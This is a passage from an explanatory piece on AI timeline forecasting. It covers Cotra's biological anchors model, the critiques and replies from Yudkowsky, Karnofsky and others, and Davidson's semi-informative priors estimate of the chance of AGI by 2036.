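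The evolution anchor covers the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra estimated the period at about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s, and assumed a population of 10<sup>21</sup>:

10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s per animal = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

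Cotra thought researchers could probably use less computation than evolution did. Natural populations are larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution performed in a second, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the earliest animals with neurons. But Cotra left the median unchanged, partly to allow for anything her quick estimate had missed.

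### How Cotra weighted the anchors

The table gives the medians and weights, with the assumptions about algorithmic progress that she used to turn them into dates.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% | 3 years | 100 times |
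| Genome | 3×10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2 years | 100,000 times |
| None of these | higher than evolution | 10% | not applicable | not applicable |

Epoch AI's guide reverses the weights for the short and long horizons, but Cotra gives 20% to the short and 15% to the long.

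Cotra set the weights partly by estimating how likely a given amount of computation was to be enough. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount or less would be enough, and could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or below. In the remaining 10% of cases, she assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, and regarded that anchor as a cautious default because it included no shortcuts. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought researchers would probably find some shortcuts, though perhaps not enough to reduce a horizon of months to one of seconds.

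These judgements were subjective, and Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she had received concerned the weights. When she gave the anchors equal weight as a check, the median hardly moved, but the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years changed considerably. This sensitivity was a notable weakness because Open Philanthropy cared most about the chance of an early arrival.

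### Three trends and a worked example

The other inputs determine how quickly computation becomes affordable. For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less training compute to match a leading image classifier from 2012. The requirement had therefore halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers had been working directly on image recognition and could not practise on a transformative model in the same way. She set higher limits on total improvement for the anchors that required more computation, because they had more room to improve.

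In 2020, a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of about 2 million. The price had recently been halving only every three or four years, but she expected new chips to restore the earlier pace.

Spending would change fastest at first. AlphaStar's final training run, the most expensive in any published paper, had cost about $1 million. Cotra expected the largest run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and then to double in cost every two years until it reached 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the world's largest economy. She assumed that this GDP would grow by 3% a year. She based the 1% limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, from which she inferred that a government might spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. She expected transformative AI to be worth more,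 so she allowed 1% a year for five years, and she assumed that the final training run would account for a fifth of a project's total cost.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. At 2020 prices, its 3×10<sup>34</sup> FLOP would have cost $3×10<sup>17</sup>, thousands of times the world's annual output. The following simplified calculation takes US GDP as $21 trillion in 2020 and lets each trend run at a steady rate until it reaches its limit:

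| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Spending on the largest run | FLOP available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5×10<sup>33</sup> | 4×10<sup>17</sup> | $1 billion | 4×10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2035 | 2×10<sup>32</sup> | 6×10<sup>18</sup> | $32 billion | 2×10<sup>29</sup> |
| 2040 | 3×10<sup>31</sup> | 3×10<sup>19</sup> | $180 billion | 5×10<sup>30</sup> |
| 2045 | 3×10<sup>31</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | $440 billion | 5×10<sup>31</sup> |

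Available computation first exceeds the requirement in about 2044. In Cotra's own version, the trends slow gradually as they approach their limits, which tends to make the date later.

The same arithmetic shows why the median can be fairly stable even though the inputs are so uncertain. While all three trends continue, the gap between the computation required and the computation available shrinks tenfold about every two and a half years, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two or three years. Once algorithmic progress and spending reach their limits, the gap shrinks mainly because hardware gets cheaper, and the same error moves the date by seven or eight years.

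To test the forecast's stability, Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors and none to the genome anchor, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth, slower hardware progress and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. But his changes partly offset one another, so the test does not show how far the date would move if all the errors were in the same direction.

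### The forecast and its caveats

Combining the six anchors gave roughly an 8% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. These estimates supported Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% by 2036.

The anchors' dates were closer together than their FLOP estimates. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* reports that the probability was at least 50% by 2060 under every anchor except evolution. Under the evolution anchor, it reached 50% around 2090 and then stayed there. The curves flatten late in the century because Cotra's limits on algorithms and hardware have taken effect by then, so only economic growth makes more computation affordable.

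The 2052 date estimates when training a transformative model becomes affordable, and Cotra then had to judge when transformative AI would arrive. It could arrive later, because developers also need suitable data and training environments, have to make their systems reliable, and might face regulation or a collapse in research. It could arrive earlier if several specialised systems together transformed the economy before anyone could afford to train a single general one, if a model was superhuman at some valuable tasks while still worse than people at others, or if the limits she assumed on progress proved too strict.

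Cotra expected the problems that delay AI to matter most in the near term, when researchers have little time to solve them or find other routes. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky summarised her view that the forecast was probably too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative beyond 50 years. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancelled out near the median, so she rounded the date for transformative AI from 2052 to 2050, which also avoided suggesting too much precision.

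She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, treated this range as roughly a 90% confidence interval for the median. The range for the arrival date itself is much wider, since someone with a median of 2050 may still give substantial probability to 2035 or 2090. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the required computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should remain very uncertain after reading the report. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible.

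The calculation also leaves out how long training takes. Filan pointed out that a developer might be able to pay for a run that would last decades. Cotra thought this was unlikely to matter much for the anchors that require less compute, because developers can often process large amounts of data in parallel. With 100 million data points, for example, a model might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 successive updates. She was less confident about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons, where a model must go through years of subjective experience before it gets any feedback.

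Cotra acknowledged that, of the forecast's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. In the simplified medium-horizon calculation, halving the requirement every year instead of every two years would bring the date forward to about 2036 if there were no limit. With the limit of 1,000, the faster rate makes no difference, because the requirement reaches that limit before 2044 either way.

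## The dispute over dating AI by comparison with biology

Between 2020 and 2022, some critics of Cotra's report denied that the computation in brains, genomes or evolution was evidence of when AI would arrive. Others accepted her framework but disagreed with her numbers.

The best-known attack was Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published in December 2021. In it, he argues with an imaginary Moravec in 1988, then with someone who has added up the computation performed by evolution, and finally with Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky wrote every side of these exchanges, so Karnofsky's reply, published later that month, is a better guide to what Open Philanthropy thought.

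### Whether brains and machines use computation in comparable ways

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power is easy to graph. The brain indicates how much computing power evolution needed, but engineers use different methods and may need a very different amount. As knowledge accumulates, the computing power required should fall until the growing supply meets it, which is a reason to expect AGI eventually but doesn't show when it will arrive.

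Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. Nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that a forecast based on computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how each uses it.

Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), answered that computation had tracked AI progress better than energy had. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power for computing, if machines had begun to recognise images and speech as their power use approached the brain's, and if they had shown insect-like abilities at insect-like power. He thought the equivalent conditions roughly held for computation. The insect comparison is the weakest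 of the three, because it relies on judging a StarCraft program to be about as sophisticated as a bee.

Paul Christiano had given another reason to think biology informative by comparing natural systems with human-made devices that do similar jobs. Cotra used such comparisons to estimate how much less efficient than the brain a machine would be. If nature usually outperforms engineers by a limited factor, a machine may need an amount of computation within a few factors of ten of the brain's.

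This evidence is weak. Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that Christiano's ratios span five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and change over time. Solar power technology was several orders of magnitude worse than its natural equivalent a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now. Ways of capturing sunlight are also easier to compare than ways of producing intelligence, which has no agreed measure. Alexander still found the comparison helpful because it suggested that the gap was finite and that a forecaster could allow for it with wider error bars.

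Yudkowsky was confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind that used less computation than the brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another in that time, so it can do some tasks with much less computation. He thought this showed that such a mind was possible in principle, but not when anyone would know how to build it.

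### The record of earlier forecasts

Moravec predicted in 1988 that by about 2010 the best supercomputers would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, his estimate for the brain, and that human-level AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra attributed this to Moravec leaving out the computation needed for training.

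Yudkowsky thought this correction did not address the deeper mistake. In 1988 programmers typically wrote a chess program and ran it without a huge training phase in between, so Moravec could not have known that training would come to require the most computation. A forecaster in 2020 might be just as ignorant of what the eventual method would require.

He also cited Platt's law, a joke by the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a rounded median of 2050, fits it exactly. Yudkowsky suggested that adjustable inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had helped produce a date that sounded reasonable.

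Karnofsky thought the law was much less exact than that. When Matthew Barnett, another critic of the report, fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, the line gave a gap of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. After he removed every forecast of a date later than 2100, the median gap was 25 years. Karnofsky's median for transformative AI was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had read the same report and arrived at 15 years or less.

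He also defended Moravec, arguing that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020 was impressively close, at least compared with the common view that the subject was not worth thinking about. That defence relies on a date nobody yet knew, and a forecast can be close for bad reasons. The earlier failures are also awkward evidence for Yudkowsky because, as Alexander noted, Moravec had expected AI too soon, while Yudkowsky believed that Cotra expected it too late.

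### New methods and the soft upper bound

Yudkowsky expected AI sooner because researchers look for methods that need less computation. He doubted that anyone would reach AGI by training a brain-sized network as Cotra described, even with faster algorithms. If AGI arrived by 2040, he expected it to come from a method that forecasters in 2021 did not know. He suggested that people who insisted on biological comparisons treat evolution and a single brain as two ends of a scale. In his view, the invention of gradient descent had moved the computing requirement about ten orders of magnitude from evolution's end towards the brain's, and later discoveries would probably move it further.

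Yudkowsky objected that the steady halving of the compute requirement in Cotra's model could not represent a change of method, and he found its implications for past systems implausible. It seemed to imply that researchers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with older kinds of network and only about twice the compute. It also seemed to imply that they could have achieved professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players.

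Astral Codex Ten collected replies that several researchers posted under his essay. Carl Shulman pointed out that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find new methods. Mark Xu suggested that each method has a range within which extra compute improves it. A new method may be only modestly better than an old one within the old one's range, but the old one stops improving beyond it. Performance could then rise fairly smoothly with compute even though no single method could have produced the whole rise.

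Christiano gave an example from chess, where the program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that tournament with about 50 times less compute, and with modern hardware it could have spent over 1,000 times less. Hardware therefore seems to have mattered more. But if the goal is to play as well as programs did in 2015, software seems far more important, because the old programs could not reach that level with any amount of compute. Yudkowsky's examples were of this second kind. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked why a smooth relation between compute and performance should persist across very different algorithms, which Xu's picture does not explain.

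Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that space travel will arrive in the year when ships become as large as the Moon. With some fudging, this method gives 2052. The analogy is less damaging than it looks, because computation can sometimes replace understanding, whereas a larger ship cannot replace knowledge of rockets. With enough computation, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game.

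Karnofsky's reply relied on this kind of substitution. It quoted Cotra's argument that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may take that route or a cheaper one. A new method would make AI arrive earlier than the model implied, so the model gives a "soft upper bound" on the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms people had made but still found the method useful. He was also less sure than Yudkowsky that a new approach would replace deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade.

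An expensive way of building AI sets an upper bound only if it would work. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with existing techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design would probably work after decades of further innovation. Their disagreement about the bound depended largely on this technical question, which neither could settle in 2021.

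Both positions had internal problems. Yudkowsky had called the estimate uninformative and predictably too late, but he conceded in the dialogue that these were separate claims, and he based the second on his own view of AI. He declined to give a median year, though he acknowledged that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Karnofsky was defending an upper bound, whereas Cotra had presented the result as a central estimate because she expected other obstacles to cause offsetting delays. Karnofsky accepted that the report offered no positive argument to change the minds of people who held shorter timelines for unrelated reasons. His main objection to short timelines was that their proponents had the burden of proof and lacked strong arguments.

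### Whether evolution sets a limit

The evolution anchor was meant to be the most secure bound, since evolution did produce intelligence. Jennifer Lin, in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), questioned whether researchers could repeat the search even with enough compute. They would first have to specify a set of designs that a computer can search efficiently and that includes one able to scale to AGI, and nobody knows how to do that. A search using 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP will fail if the set leaves out every design that works, and it could need far more compute if the set is too large.

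The 10<sup>41</sup> figure also covers only the animals' nervous systems. A simulated animal needs an environment to learn from, and critics' estimates for simulating the whole Earth range from 10<sup>45</sup> to 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP, depending on the level of detail. Researchers might be able to use a much simpler simulated world, but they would need to know which details mattered.

A commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that the 10% probability Cotra gave to needing more computation than evolution used already covered both designs that a search could not find and a lack of suitable training environments. Lin's objection is therefore partly about how high that probability should be. If it were 50%, and the other weights shrank in proportion, the chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2100 would fall from 78% to about 43%.

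The less extreme anchors faced a similar problem with data. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-3's developers were lucky to have a vast supply of written text, and that harder tasks might have no equivalent. The response was that developers can buy data. A company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to collect data and build training environments. That might be enough for tasks whose requirements are well understood, but the company would have to know what data to ask for.

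### Hardware, algorithms and other inputs

Barnett accepted the general approach, but in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* he noted that the estimates of required compute span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and he doubted that the arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. He also thought Cotra's hardware forecast was optimistic, because the price of computation had recently been halving about every 3.5 years rather than every 2.5.

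Karnofsky's *Replies to Ancient Tweets* points to a cautious version of the forecast in Cotra's report. This version uses the 3.5-year figure, caps total hardware improvement at a factor of 10,000, and makes several other inputs more conservative. It still gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which supports the claim that such AI is reasonably likely this century, but its median is almost 50 years later than Cotra's main estimate.

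The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the result depended less on the biology than on a guess, mostly about whether Moore's law, the long trend of exponential improvement in computer chips, would continue for many decades. With no further hardware progress, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. An improvement of about 860 times raised this to 52%, and the much larger improvement that Cotra assumed raised it to 78%.

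The forecast does depend on how far hardware improves, but not to an unusual degree. Each tenfold improvement adds roughly six or seven percentage points to the probability, about what one would expect when the probability is spread over some 20 orders of magnitude. When hardware stops improving also matters much less for forecasts of the next 10 or 20 years, the period most important to a funder. In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he had never fully understood the objection, since every forecast has background assumptions and a model can still be useful if they hold.

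Nostalgebraist made a more damaging criticism, almost in passing, about algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist praised Cotra's openness about how little time she had spent on that input but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. He added that the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. If she had given those inputs probability distributions too, the forecast would have shown more uncertainty about an early arrival. Her estimate of algorithmic progress later proved to be the least accurate of the model's inputs.

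### One framework, dates from 2030 to 2055

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, kept Cotra's framework but thought much less compute would be enough. In a 2021 essay, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he imagined that researchers in 2020 had a trillion times more computing power and described projects they might attempt, including a vastly larger version of AlphaStar and a simulation of evolution. He thought it very likely that at least one would produce transformative AI, whereas Cotra's weights implied a roughly even chance. Someone that confident in a trillionfold increase should also give a fair probability to much smaller increases being enough. Kokotajlo's median estimate for transformative AI was near 2030.

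Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment research, dropped the genome anchor and gave more weight to shorter horizons. His median was about 2055. Those two changes alone would tend to make the date earlier than 2052, so other judgements must have made it later.

The gap between 2030 and the 2050s corresponds to a very large disagreement about compute. Under Cotra's own trends, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and ten years of better algorithms would make that equivalent to roughly 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Her medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3×10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much.

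The framework can produce both dates because one of its inputs changes by a factor of 100,000. That is not a flaw in its arithmetic, since such a change would alter any formula's answer, and the framework at least shows where the disagreement lies. Two people who argue about "2030" and "2050" can instead argue about whether 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is enough, which later training runs can test. But the spread is a reason not to treat 2050 as a finding of biology. The anchors left a range of some 20 orders of magnitude, and each person's judgement about where to look within it largely determined the date.

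*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay that sides with Yudkowsky, argues that Kokotajlo improved the model by replacing the biological estimates with his own, and that estimating the required compute was always the hard part. The essay also explains why combining many rough guesses may not help. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. This works only if every guess is roughly right. If one has no connection to the real quantity, the answer will be unreliable however carefully the others are made. Yudkowsky's and Lin's objections are of this kind. If they are right, better inputs would not repair the method. Barnett, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo and Shah were mostly disputing values that a reader could change in Cotra's spreadsheet. Nostalgebraist's criticism falls in between,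 because it concerned which inputs deserved the effort.

In his cautious 2022 assessment, Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, which was close to the median on the forecasting site Metaculus and not far from the 2062 that AI researchers had given in a survey. The agreement might mean that the different methods were accurate, or that everyone was settling on a date that sounded reasonable. Part of the agreement arises because even large differences in the compute requirement move the date by only a few years while all three of Cotra's trends continue.

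Alexander wrote that the report had changed his view by more than "literally zero", mainly because of Christiano's artifacts and Shulman's argument about hardware. It hardly changed his timeline, which was already an average of similar forecasts. He also doubted that moving towards Yudkowsky's earlier dates would change much in practice, because funders were already eager to pay for promising safety research, whether it would take five years or thirty.

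## Estimating the chance of AGI without looking at AI progress: Davidson's semi-informative priors

Cotra and her critics disagreed about what brains and existing AI systems reveal about future AI. In March 2021, Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* set most of that evidence aside. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computation they use, and whether they have built AGI yet, but nothing else about what their systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by a given year.

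Davidson's estimate is a prior, a probability assigned before considering further evidence. Readers can then raise or lower it based on actual progress in AI. He focused on 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, although that estimate was for transformative AI rather than AGI.

### Where Laplace's rule goes wrong

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that, before any trials, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Under the resulting "rule of succession", after *n* trials with the same result, the next has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of turning out differently.

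If each year of AI research is a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 also failed, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. Multiplying the chances of failure for the 16 years to the end of 2036 gives:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%. But the same rule gives researchers starting out in 1956 an implausibly high chance of building AGI, 50% in their first year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

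Laplace's rule assumes almost total ignorance, but people in 1956 already knew that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed within a year. If the initial estimate of the chance of success is much too high, it will still be too high after 64 years of failure.

### A lower chance on the first trial

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials but let the chance of success on the first one, the first-trial probability *p*, be much lower than one half. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

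1 / (*n* + 1/*p*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *p* is 1/2. Davidson's preferred value for yearly trials was 1/300. The annual chance then falls from 1/300 at the start to 1/364 after 64 failures, and the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is:

1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%

With this value of *p*, a person in 1956 would have given AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years and a 50% chance within 299. Sixty-four years of failure would not have been surprising, so those failures change the forecast only a little. If the trials had begun in 2021, the chance of AGI in the first 16 years would have been 5.1%.

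The formula also solves the problem of trial length. If trials last a month instead of a year, a smaller *p* can keep the chance of success over, say, the first 20 years the same.

Davidson's full formula has another setting, the number of virtual successes, which controls how much each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. He usually set it to 1, which gives the formula above. If *p* is 1/100, fifty failures then reduce the annual chance to 1/150. With a setting of 0.1, they would reduce it to 1/600, a change he thought far too large, and with 10, only to 1/105, which he thought too small a change. He considered anything from 0.5 to 1 reasonable. With *p* at 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

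### Setting *p* from other research

Davidson chose *p* by comparing AGI with four groups of similar cases, or reference classes. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is explicitly trying to build. The 11 successes he listed took a median of 75 years. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary, gives nuclear energy as an example. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, but by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb and by 1951 a nuclear power plant. Because a list of successes makes research look easier than it is, Davidson took a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years as a conservative estimate, which gives a *p* of 1/300. A more optimistic estimate, a 50% chance in 50 years, gives 1/50.

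Technologies that transform work and society suggest a lower estimate, because there have been so few. Davidson counted two such changes, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. He assumed that they are more likely in years with more technological progress, and progress is much faster now than in ancient times. On that assumption, the chance of a transformative development in 1957 was between 1/130 and 1/40, far above the average of two in 10,000 years. The chance of AGI should be lower, since it is only one form such a development could take.

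He also considered the other ambitious technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. If each had the same chance as AGI, a high *p* would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs in the next decade, which suggested keeping *p* below about 1/100. Finally, AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. This was his best data, but he gave it the least weight because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

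Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for *p*, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The formula determines how much to learn from failure, but the forecast depends mostly on the choice of *p*. When *p* is small, doubling it nearly doubles the forecast.

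### Why the start date matters little

The start date for the trials is also debatable. Davidson tried 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a computer as fast as the brain, by Carlsmith's estimate, and 1945, the date he gave for the first digital computer. He also tried 1650, around the time philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The table shows the resulting chance of AGI by 2036 with yearly trials.

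| *p* | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1945 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The modern start dates give similar answers unless *p* is high, because someone who already expects AGI to take centuries learns little from a few extra decades of failure. One could argue for starting in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. The chance by 2036 would then fall to about 0.2% if each ancient year counted as much as a year of modern research. But when Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 was equivalent to only 139 to 220 modern years. With *p* at 1/300, the chance was then about 3%.

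### Counting researchers and computation

If each trial is a year, a year in which ten people worked on AI counts the same as a year in which 20,000 did. Davidson therefore tried counting a new trial each time the total research effort since the field began grew by a fixed percentage. He used a percentage because discoveries tend to become harder to make. If every year of one researcher's work counted equally, a steadily growing field would make AGI much more likely in one period than before or after it. The annual chance of success would also stay just as high after 1,000 years of failure.

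The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so Davidson treated that growth rate as equivalent to one trial a year. AI papers had been increasing by about 11% a year, which implies roughly 2.6 trials a year. That makes about 165 failures by 2020 and 41 more trials by 2036. With *p* still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

1 − 464/505 ≈ 8%

The estimate rises by less than a factor of 2.6 because faster growth also means more past failures. Other sources put the growth in researchers between 3% and 21% a year, which gives estimates from about 3% to 11%.

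The estimate rises further if a trial is defined as a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Davidson assumed that 1% more research was worth about as much as 5% more compute, based on the same OpenAI study of image classifiers that Cotra had used for algorithmic progress. He expected the price of compute to fall a hundredfold by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million by that year, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

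He also tried setting *p* from biology. If there is a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the chance by 2036 is 12%, averaged over the two spending assumptions. Using the computation performed by evolution instead, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, raised the chance to about 17%, even though the requirement was far larger, because the trials started later. They began only when a training run exceeded the computation a brain performs in two weeks, on the theory that developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to remove its faults. Training runs had passed that point only recently, so there were few failures to count.

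Another version spread the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between those two weeks and evolution, with 20% reserved for higher requirements, and gave 22%. The four methods averaged 15%. Davidson acknowledged that the biological versions departed from the spirit of the project. They also use numbers from Carlsmith and Cotra, so his final estimate is not a fully independent check on theirs.

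### The combined estimate

Davidson combined these approaches by giving each an initial weight, chosen by intuition, and then adjusting the weights to reflect that no one had built AGI by 2020. If one approach had given that outcome a 50% chance and another 25%, the first would double in weight relative to the second. He also gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and each year without AGI increases that weight.

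| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* for yearly trials | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
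| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The adjustment matters most when some approaches strongly imply that AGI should already exist. With yearly trials and equal initial weights on values of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 for *p*, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% if the weights stay fixed and 5.4% if they change with the evidence.

Davidson's central estimate of 8% is close to Karnofsky's 10%, which makes a forecast of that size look less extreme. The report gives much less support to the idea that AGI is likely this century. Even its high estimate for 2100 is only 35%, far below the figures from Cotra's biological anchors, so anyone who thinks AGI is probable by then needs evidence that Davidson left out.

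His result also weakens the common sceptical argument that decades of failure make AGI very unlikely to come soon. He found that past failure tends to keep the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 below about 15%, but cannot by itself justify an estimate much below 5%. To reach 1%, a person must have believed in 1956, before any attempts had failed, that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

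### Reviews and objections

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern reviewed the full report. In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson discussed the objection that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. He tested models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, keeping the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same as in the original model. With *p* at 1/300 in the original model, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and to 6.9% for 100, because these models give less probability to the early years and more to later ones.

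The estimates stay close only because the person in isolation does not know how many achievements remain. If AGI still required three independent achievements, and people had worked on each for 64 years without success, even Laplace's generous rule would give a 0.8% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's answer therefore defends the prior, but it is a weak reply to someone with good reason to think that several distinct breakthroughs are still needed.

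One reviewer considered the report the most serious attempt they had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but would not bet money on its conclusions. A single probability doesn't show how unsure its author is. For example, the chance of heads is put at 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted estimates and choose the action that limits the worst-case regret.

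Davidson illustrated the difference with a choice about whether to fund AI safety research. Funding it is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while doing nothing is worth 1 either way. If one of five equally credible estimates has AGI near, the average value is 0.6 for funding and 1 for doing nothing. But the worst regret is 1 for funding and 2 for doing nothing, so the cautious rule favours funding. He replied that comparing such rules properly would require a model of the available actions and their payoffs, and that he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. This is a substantial gap for a funder, because the same 8% can lead to different grants under different rules.

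Reviewers also suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. These would make AGI look much harder. Davidson treated AGI differently because most experts think it is possible in principle, a serious field is working on it, and humans show that general intelligence can exist. He claimed only that he could derive somewhat meaningful limits from his four classes, not that they were the most relevant ones. He also published an online tool so that readers could enter their own numbers.

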